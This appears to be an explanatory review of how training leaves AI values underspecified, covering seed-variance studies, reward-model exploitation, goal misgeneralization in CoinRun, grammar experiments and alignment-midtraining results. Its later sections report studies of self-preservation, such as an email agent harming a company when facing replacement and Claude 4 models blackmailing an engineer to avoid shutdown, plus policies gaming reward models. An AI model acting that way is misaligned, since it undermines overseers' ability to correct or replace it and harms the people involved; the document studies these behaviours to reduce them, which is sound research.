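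Their medical cases include a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in some random starting weights, then tested them on 3,712 ordinary images and on 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera, and the smaller number of images didn't easily explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies predicted disease with almost the same reliability on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

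The researchers also pretrained BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, from five different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 copies did well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then had each copy rate how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some copies and 0.7 in others, and it had little to do with how well a copy did on the ordinary test. The task therefore neither required nor prevented the stereotype. Copies from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another.

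McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an even larger spread while varying less between copies. They started all 100 copies from the same pretrained BERT and changed only the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. Many sentence pairs in the special test used the same words with different grammar, so a model that only compared words would get them wrong.

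| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passive sentences ("The student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't imply "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last two tests. The copies disagreed about swapped sentences, but nearly all of them made the same mistake on passive sentences. On the ordinary test, all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, although McCoy and colleagues think some of the test's labels for those examples were incorrect.

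*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the copies that used grammar and the copies that matched words in separate basins. A basin is a region of low-error weight settings, separated from other such regions by higher-error settings. This suggests that the two groups learned different rules, rather than the weaker copies learning the same rule less well.

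Some of the variation between copies in such studies is noise, because a finite test set will suit some copies better than others by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much variation would remain if the test set were unlimited. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the actual test set and an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one. For the larger BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between copies. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be noise of this kind.

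### What the pretraining seed changes

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause of such differences in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They pretrained 278 small transformers, which differed only in random seed, on statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. The training text contained seven kinds of geometric statement but never gave the cities' coordinates, so each model had to infer their layout from these statements.

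They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalization test mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

The models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Choosing by pretraining loss would hardly have helped, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of those 15. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variation in accuracy.

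Accuracy on the familiar kind of case didn't reliably predict which models would generalize either. Across all the models, it had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy on mixed groups, but half the models reached 0.89 or more on familiar cases, including many that failed on mixed groups. Accuracy very early in fine-tuning was more useful, because models that would later generalize learned the familiar cases faster.

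Yang and Park suspected that the difference came from the models' internal maps of the cities. To test this, they changed the maps in a separate version of the experiment by giving the network the true coordinates directly during pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the gain came from the correct layout and not just from having a fixed label for each city.

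They also transferred a map from a model that generalized well to one that did not. They continued the weak model's pretraining while pulling its fifth-layer activity toward the strong model's, and did the same during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the weak model to copy the strong model's output probabilities. A third recipient had seen no pretraining statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

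| Treatment | Weak model 1 | Weak model 2 | Model pretrained with the groups apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the strong model's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the strong model's internal map | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying outputs made the models behave more alike on the pretraining text, but it did not transfer the ability to generalize. In models pretrained with the groups apart, the maps stayed separate in all 25 runs, even after later training on statements that related the two groups.

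A model with a poor map can still do well on familiar cases because ordinary fine-tuning lets it distort the map until the examples fit. When Yang and Park penalized changes to the map in another experiment, models with poor maps could no longer learn even the familiar cases well, and accuracy on those cases became a better guide to generalization. This complicates the hopeful position on values, because a model could fit the feedback well by reshaping its concepts to suit the examples instead of selecting one it already has.

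Yang and Park repeated the transfer in Pythia, a family of public language models that has ten pretraining runs at each of the two sizes they used, 160 and 410 million parameters. They taught the models invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in, then asked for the countries of 160 people for whom training had never combined the two facts. At the smaller size, transferring a strong model's tenth-layer representation raised the weakest model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that pulled the same layer toward the model's own original state gave only 0.26. At the larger size, transfers at deep layers beat this kind of control with no overlap between runs in 22 of 24 settings, while transfers at shallower layers added little or nothing.

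These results are strong evidence that pretrained representations affect generalization in the systems tested, but they don't show which property of a representation matters. Simple measures of the maps' geometry barely predicted the outcome. Testing whether a linear formula could compute the new task's answer from the model's activity before fine-tuning predicted it better, but still missed more than half of the 15 good models.

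Linear readability also appears to matter for generalization in larger models. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary labels based on facts they already knew, such as "crab" for places in Europe. A model that learns to label Paris "crab" may or may not extend the label to Munich. Across 70 relations in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this generalization correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear formula could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation stayed at 0.70 or above after adjusting for several other factors, including how well the model recalled the original facts. The study compares relations within a model rather than models trained from different seeds, but it suggests that a model could recite what people value without being able to build on that knowledge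 when it learns from feedback.

### Reward models that agree until a policy exploits them

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs. Reinforcement learning can produce them by itself, because the answers a reward model scores highly may look nothing like the answers raters compared. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to reward models during this process. For each of three tasks and three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they fine-tuned five pretrained networks five times each. The resulting 25 reward models differed only in random seed, unlike the ones built on Gemma and Llama.

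The reward models scored almost the same on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted raters' choices between assistant answers with an average accuracy of 69.2% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. This happened at every size, on both the dialogue task and a summarization task. Reinforcement learning against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more with one another, so they tended to overestimate the same answers.

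One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's error counts for less. In the summarization task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging five reward models that differed in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90%. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, which may inflate all three figures. When a separate language model judged the answers, it found more cases than the larger reward model did in which further reinforcement learning made them worse.

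Ensembles fail when their members share an error. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half the answers were lists, and the same happened with three of its five members when each was used alone. Training against one ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, while training against another, which had been trained to check facts, led to short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can capture uncertainty about close calls but may fail to capture it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

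*UMM-RM* (2025) lists several later attempts to get the benefits of an ensemble with less compute. Some put several output layers on one shared network, some give each member a small add-on module, and one averages the weights of separately trained reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the early work on add-on modules and weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning. That work therefore lacked the variation between pretraining runs, which had helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

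### Whether one unusual test predicts another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model that does well on one unfamiliar kind of case also does well on others. The researchers used two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on one of two datasets to judge whether one sentence implies another, and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other datasets. A model that improves on the ordinary test usually improves elsewhere too, so they subtracted the score predicted by its ordinary performance from its score on each of the seven datasets. They then checked whether beating the prediction on one dataset went with beating it on another.

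They found no general pattern. Scores on the same two tests could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another, and the relations were no stronger in larger models. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. The study covers a single task and compares stages of the same training runs, so it doesn't directly measure differences between seeds. But D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between stress tests across their 100 BERT copies, except for some tests of the same weakness. A model's good results on a set of moral dilemmas may therefore be of little help in predicting its response to the desire-editing procedure, beyond what its general competence would predict.

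### What a seed study of values could establish

Suppose developers train ten models on the same feedback and ask each whether the would-be novelist should have the procedure. If four recommend it and six advise against it, the feedback and the inductive bias together did not determine the answer. Developers can draw this conclusion without knowing the right answer, which makes the test unusually practical for values. They could also use it to find questions that need more feedback.

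If all ten advise against it, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 26% of further runs would recommend it (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). With 100 unanimous runs, the limit falls to about 3%. These figures apply only to runs of the same procedure. D'Amour and colleagues argue that changing seeds understates how much training leaves undetermined, because developers also make arbitrary choices, such as batch size and learning rate. If the ten models all come from one pretrained network, they would also share whatever that pretraining happened to produce.

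Even if all ten models agreed, their verdict might not be the intended one, as the lists and the passive sentences show. They might all advise against the procedure because they had learned to distrust new medical treatments. They would then give the intended verdict about the novelist but an unintended one about a harmless new drug.

We can't tell from these experiments how often runs would disagree about values. Researchers designed most of the tests to expose shortcuts, so the results probably overstate disagreement on typical new inputs. The largest networks the researchers pretrained from several seeds had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

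Underspecification is also a reason for hope, because some of the models that fit the data equally well may already behave as intended. In an example from D'Amour and colleagues, copies of a system that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients relied to different degrees on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. When the researchers removed the time information, the system did just as well on the ordinary test. They could do this because they knew which cue the model shouldn't use. Doing the same for values would again require cases with a known intended answer.

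## What networks learn when the training data fit two rules

Researchers can choose an intended rule and a rival, train a network on data that fit both, and test it on cases where the two disagree. Because they chose the rules, they know the intended answer in each case. Linguists call this setup a poverty-of-the-stimulus design, after the argument that children hear too little speech to work out the rules of their language from it alone. The cheese conversations described earlier apply the same design to preferences. Researchers can also add disambiguating examples, which fit only the intended rule, and see how many it takes to change the outcome.

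### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

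This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The developers had specified the reward correctly. The outcome was consistent across seeds, which points to a shared inductive bias rather than luck in particular runs.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. This result counts against the simple counting argument, because a huge number of odd rules, such as "look for the coin only near the end", would also fit those training levels.

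A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers scattered the training cheese over increasingly wide regions around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

A network may also learn a rule that nobody had listed as a possibility. Each CoinRun agent had a part that chose its moves and a part that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The part that estimated reward had learned something like "be at the wall", and the part that chose moves had learned something like "keep going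 right", rather than "get the coin".

### How much disambiguating data it takes

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can still produce the wrong rule when a small share of levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can end with this mouse. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't model inductive bias.

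It did happen in their experiments with three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% disambiguating levels in two games and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had tested no shares between 0% and 2%, so their result could give the impression that any small number of moved coins would be enough.

The proposed alternative trains the agent to minimize regret, the gap between its score on a level and the best possible score on that level. A second program keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often until it learns to go to the cheese. In the corner game, every version of this method worked with 1% disambiguating levels. The strongest version, which computed the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share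 tested, down to 0.001%.

But the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game when it had to estimate the best score from experience. When the training data contained no disambiguating levels, the method succeeded only if the program could create some by editing other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in these rare cases, though they acknowledge that it may not be in practice. This assumption is demanding for values, because nobody can compute regret without knowing the best answer.

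### Keeping both rules and asking which was meant

Another approach is to keep several rules that fit the data and choose among them later. One method, DivDis, gives a network several output layers that all fit the training labels and penalizes them for giving related answers on new, unlabeled data. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the coin problem in *CoinRun*.

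Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward there. An algorithm compared the two sets of images and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person who looked at one picture typical of each could say which was meant, and the agent then trained on the new levels with that reward function. The researchers tested it and three other agents on 50,000 levels:

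| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| Pursues the one the person chose | 71.70% |

So one answer from a person added about six points to what the agent achieved by pursuing both goals. The result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is a company's proprietary product, and the test covers only one game. Pursuing both goals was also unusually easy in this game, because an agent can pick up the coin and then run to the end. The would-be novelist can't both have the procedure and refuse it, but an adviser that was unsure which rule applied could suggest that she wait.

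Asking works here because anyone can see which picture shows the coin. Pictures of the novelist before and after the procedure would not show which outcome she would endorse. The method could still be useful for values, because it would show developers that two rules fit their feedback and give them a case where the rules give different answers.

### Word order and sentence structure

The agents in these games started from random weights. Experiments on grammar show what difference pretraining makes.

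To turn an English statement into a question, we move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My yak has eaten" becomes "Has my yak eaten?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, gives the same question. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?"

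Without pretraining, networks usually learn the word-order rule. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports that ordinary networks did not learn the structural rule across tasks under any of the settings tested. Only networks built around grammatical trees learned it reliably, and they needed the correct tree for every sentence.

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, repeated the test with four pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on statements and questions that fit both rules. In a second task the models had to put active sentences into the passive, and the rival rule was to move the second noun phrase to the front. All the models did well on familiar kinds of sentence. The table shows how often they moved the correct word in English sentences on which the rules disagree:

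| Model | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM), no pretraining | 11% | 5% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | 87% | 100% |
| Multilingual T5 | 99% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | 100% |
| Multilingual BART | 59% | 80% |

When the networks without pretraining chose the wrong word, they almost always chose the one that the word-order rule picks. Versions of the pretrained models with randomized weights also relied mainly on word order, so the difference came from the pretraining text rather than from the models' size or design. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the structural rule, since multilingual BART scored 59%.

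### Learning a feature and learning to use it

This comparison of pretraining with none doesn't show how much text a model needs, but Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues had already varied the amount in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They pretrained 12 versions of the RoBERTa model on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Each of their 20 tasks paired a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" also contained the word "the", and no other training sentence contained it. A model could so sort the training sentences correctly by either feature.

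The researchers first checked that the models could learn each feature when nothing competed with it. Nearly all could, except that models with less than 100 million words of pretraining did badly on two of the grammatical features. When both features fit, however, most models relied on the surface feature. The researchers then replaced a small part of the training data with disambiguating examples:

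| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Won many tasks at 0%, but lost many others |

In one task, the public model needed only 10 disambiguating examples in 10,000 to switch to the grammatical rule. The amount of text may not be the only cause, because that model was also pretrained on news and web pages, while the others were pretrained only on Wikipedia and books.

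One counterexample in the training data isn't enough to make a network drop a surface rule, even though it logically refutes a rule that allows no exceptions. If 10 of 10,000 sentences are counterexamples, the surface rule still fits 99.9% of the data, so replacing it would improve the network's accuracy only slightly. The corner-seeking mouse likewise appears successful because its rule fits the training data.

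The strength of the bias also depended on the rival rule. The models rarely relied on sentence length, even when no training examples distinguished the two rules, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was capitalized like a title. So a result for one rival rule may be a poor guide to results for another.

In these experiments, more pretraining made the intended rule easier to select, which supports one part of the hopeful position. But the models needed far more pretraining to favor the grammatical features than to learn them, so a model can represent a category long before it acts on it.

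### Evidence from elsewhere

Pretraining text of any size will contain few cases of a truly new choice, so evidence about that choice must come from other cases. Two 2026 studies removed the direct evidence from English training text and tested whether models could compensate.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether evidence for a rule in one language helps models apply it in another. Under the structural rule they studied, the verb in "Dogs on the donkey play" agrees with its subject, "dogs", and not with the nearest noun, "donkey". They first trained small models on English, German, Russian or Japanese text, either half of which or none of which gave evidence for this rule. They then trained the models on English text without such evidence and measured how often the models favored the correct English verb. Guessing would score 50%.

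| First language | Score without evidence | Score with evidence | Gain in points | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 | 0.79 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 | −0.26 |

Only the gains from English and German were clearly above zero. In the last column, the researchers gave every word or word piece a new identity in the second stage, so that even "the" counted as two unrelated tokens. The gain from English then almost disappeared, although the grammar was the same. Keeping 1,000 shared tokens restored it. The models were small, and the researchers froze most of their weights during the second stage, so larger models in ordinary training may transfer more. On a smaller test made from natural sentences, only the gain from English was clear.

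The other study had a more hopeful result. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, rewrote phrases in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia so that no noun had two kinds of modifier, such as a number and an adjective. Of the models trained on this text, the smallest still favored the usual order in 76.0% of 150 test pairs, the middle one in 73.3% and the largest in 70.0%. For combinations such as "these two dogs", the two smaller models favored the usual order 94% of the time.

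Adjectives might go next to the noun because they are more closely associated with particular nouns. But predictions based on such associations matched the models' choices only 52 to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld don't know what produced the preference. They also point out that people's preference is strongest for combinations such as "these fluffy dogs", where the models' preference was weakest. A model can therefore make mostly the same choices as people without sharing their pattern of preferences.

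### From grammar to values

The intended rule won in quite different circumstances across these experiments:

| Case | Evidence for the intended rule | Did earlier training supply the category? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and mazes | Won with about 1 to 10% disambiguating levels, or fewer with regret-based training | No |
| Grammar without pretraining | Lost with no disambiguating examples | No |
| Grammar after 1 billion words | Won with 0.1 to 0.3% disambiguating examples | Yes, but models favored surface features |
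| Questions and passives in T5 and BART | Usually won with no disambiguating examples in fine-tuning | Yes |
| Agreement across languages | Gained at most about 5 points from evidence in the first language | Yes, but it transferred weakly |
| Order of modifiers | Won about three quarters of the time with no direct evidence | Only through related phrases |

If values worked like grammar, correcting a bias would take few examples. InstructGPT's reward model used roughly 33,000 prompts, and 0.3% of that is about 100. Developers could easily write 100 comparisons that separate reported pleasure from what people endorse on reflection. One could describe a drug that makes someone blissful while his career and friendships collapse, which most raters would reject.

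Rater approval is much harder to separate from the intended values, because it fits every label the raters give. Developers would need labels from another source, such as people with more time and information than the raters. Even then, "what careful judges approve of" would fit the new labels as well as the intended values do. The coin experiments avoid this difficulty because the game records whether the agent has the coin.

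Grammar is also a favorable case for pretraining because fluent speakers agree on how to turn a statement into a question, and ordinary text repeatedly follows the structural rule. There may be no agreed verdict on the desire-editing procedure and almost no text about it. To judge it, a model would have to combine what it has read about therapy, addiction, ambition and brainwashing, much as the models in the modifier study generalized from single modifiers to combinations they had never seen.

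In the language study, evidence transferred mainly through shared words. If evidence about values transfers the same way, a model's verdict could wrongly depend on whether the consent form reads like an advertisement for therapy or an account of brainwashing. Developers could test for this by describing the same procedure in both vocabularies and comparing the model's verdicts.

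## Experiments that vary the pretraining and keep the feedback fixed

If pretraining text lacks the evidence a model needs to extend its feedback correctly, developers can add text written to supply that evidence. Researchers test this by training models on different documents and then giving them the same fine-tuning. If the models then disagree about a new case, the difference comes from the documents or from chance, and few of these studies included enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

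### Two explanations for the same cheese

Li and colleagues midtrained two copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The documents for one copy attributed its cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the documents for the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. In areas such as art, transport and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred more affordable items. The second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

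The documents may have taught each model how to interpret the cheese conversations, so that the prior resolved an ambiguity in the feedback. Alternatively, the documents may have changed the models' values directly, so that the cheese conversations added little. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalized less well than models trained on both, which favors the first explanation.

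Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this on six models. They calculated

interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly a model shows the trait. A positive result means that the two kinds of training do more together than their separate effects would add up to. Of 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was barely so, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the interaction for American values (+0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04), while a Mistral model showed the reverse. In three models, the American documents produced stronger pro-America views without the cheese conversations than with them. The reproduction was approximate, because some of the original data and scoring code weren't available, and it used one seed per condition. Still, it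 leaves better evidence that documents can change a model's values than that they determine how it interprets feedback.

### From conversations to autonomous work

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a safety problem. They wrote principles about self-preservation, such as why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and midtrained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents about them. The fine-tuning consisted of short conversations. The test was the one described earlier, in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm. Baines and colleagues later ran the same test on the released models and got similar rates of harmful behavior:

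| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, repeated | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Documents helped at every quantity of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3, however, demonstrations with written reasoning alone did almost as well at the largest quantities, where both methods brought harmful behavior close to zero. The documents' main benefit there was that the model needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations for a comparable result.

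The content of the documents also mattered. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut the rate of such reinterpretations from 20% to 2% in Qwen2.5, while adding more detailed subrules cut it only to 12%.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the demonstrations with responses that violated the principles. Harmful behavior in the midtrained Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without the midtraining documents, it rose from 44% to 65%, so they still gave substantial protection. With 20% contrary demonstrations, the midtrained model was back at 67%, no better than after ordinary instruction training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the demonstrations were contrary.

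### Stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text about AI in models' training data, from the start of pretraining. Ordinary training text includes fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive people or resist control, so a model prompted to act as an AI assistant might predict that the assistant would do the same.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion. One saw ordinary text, and another saw text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. The other two saw ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. The test questions each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers'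 goals or to its own. The researchers had generated documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, but not for the other 1,503, which they drew from a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning:

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
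| Ordinary plus bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The last column is better evidence about value extrapolation. For each matching question, about 2,800 documents showed an AI making the right choice in a similar situation, so a good score on those questions could reflect little more than memory. The drop from 40% to 6% requires some generalization, although both sets of questions have the same format and cover similar themes.

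All the models received the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about AI systems behaving well chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on text about AI systems behaving badly also behaved better than the ordinary one, so models don't simply imitate the AI systems described in their training text. The researchers trained one model per condition, and these models were too small for realistic tests as agents.

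In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good conduct, a second on 230,000 about bad conduct, and a third on neither set. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

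The copies still ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though the differences were smaller. On chat tests of deception, blackmail and other behavior, the good-conduct and bad-conduct copies scored about the same in all but two cases. In one of those two, the bad-conduct copy behaved better. The three copies' average scores on tests of the models as agents didn't differ significantly.

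Both midtrained copies did at least as well on the chat tests as the copy trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. If so, the models weren't adopting those systems' values.

These results limit the earlier finding more than they contradict it, because OpenAI found an effect on the kind of question that Tice and colleagues had used. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its test shows that these stories did little by themselves after reasoning training. It doesn't show whether the stories would have changed how the model extended safety feedback. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the large gains came from documents and demonstrations together.

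### Falling back on the prior

A study of Anthropic's Claude models found a more lasting effect. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat without the tools that an agent uses. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model reverted to its pretraining prior and acted like an AI in a dramatic story. As partial support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

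This hypothesis directly addresses what determines how a model extends values to situations its feedback didn't cover. To test it, researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably, then gave it generic chat fine-tuning. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet with a large set of documents the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

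In a separate test on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code. The two companies' results may therefore differ because of what the later training rewarded, what the documents contained, or how the models were tested, and neither study separates these possibilities.

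Explanations also made demonstrations more effective. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that included more reasoning about ethics reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked as well as the best version of this data and used about one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

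A developer ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say the methods can't replace good rewards in reinforcement learning. They also found that trained models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so a model can evidently learn a description of a character without fully taking it on.

### A charter, a profit motive and 164 examples

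In the main experiment by Baines and colleagues, an AI clerk in an invented sea-trading world chooses crews for voyages. Under a written charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage then goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties. The charter never mentions cost. The rival rule is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

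The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter or clerks who maximize profit. A control copy read unrelated text. All three then received general instruction training and 8,192 examples in which both rules picked the same crew. The answers gave no reasons. In other versions, 164 of these examples (2%) favored one rule over the other. In the test, the rules always disagreed. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew:

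| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% favoring profit | With 2% favoring the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable, including 38% of those in the cell with no charter choices.

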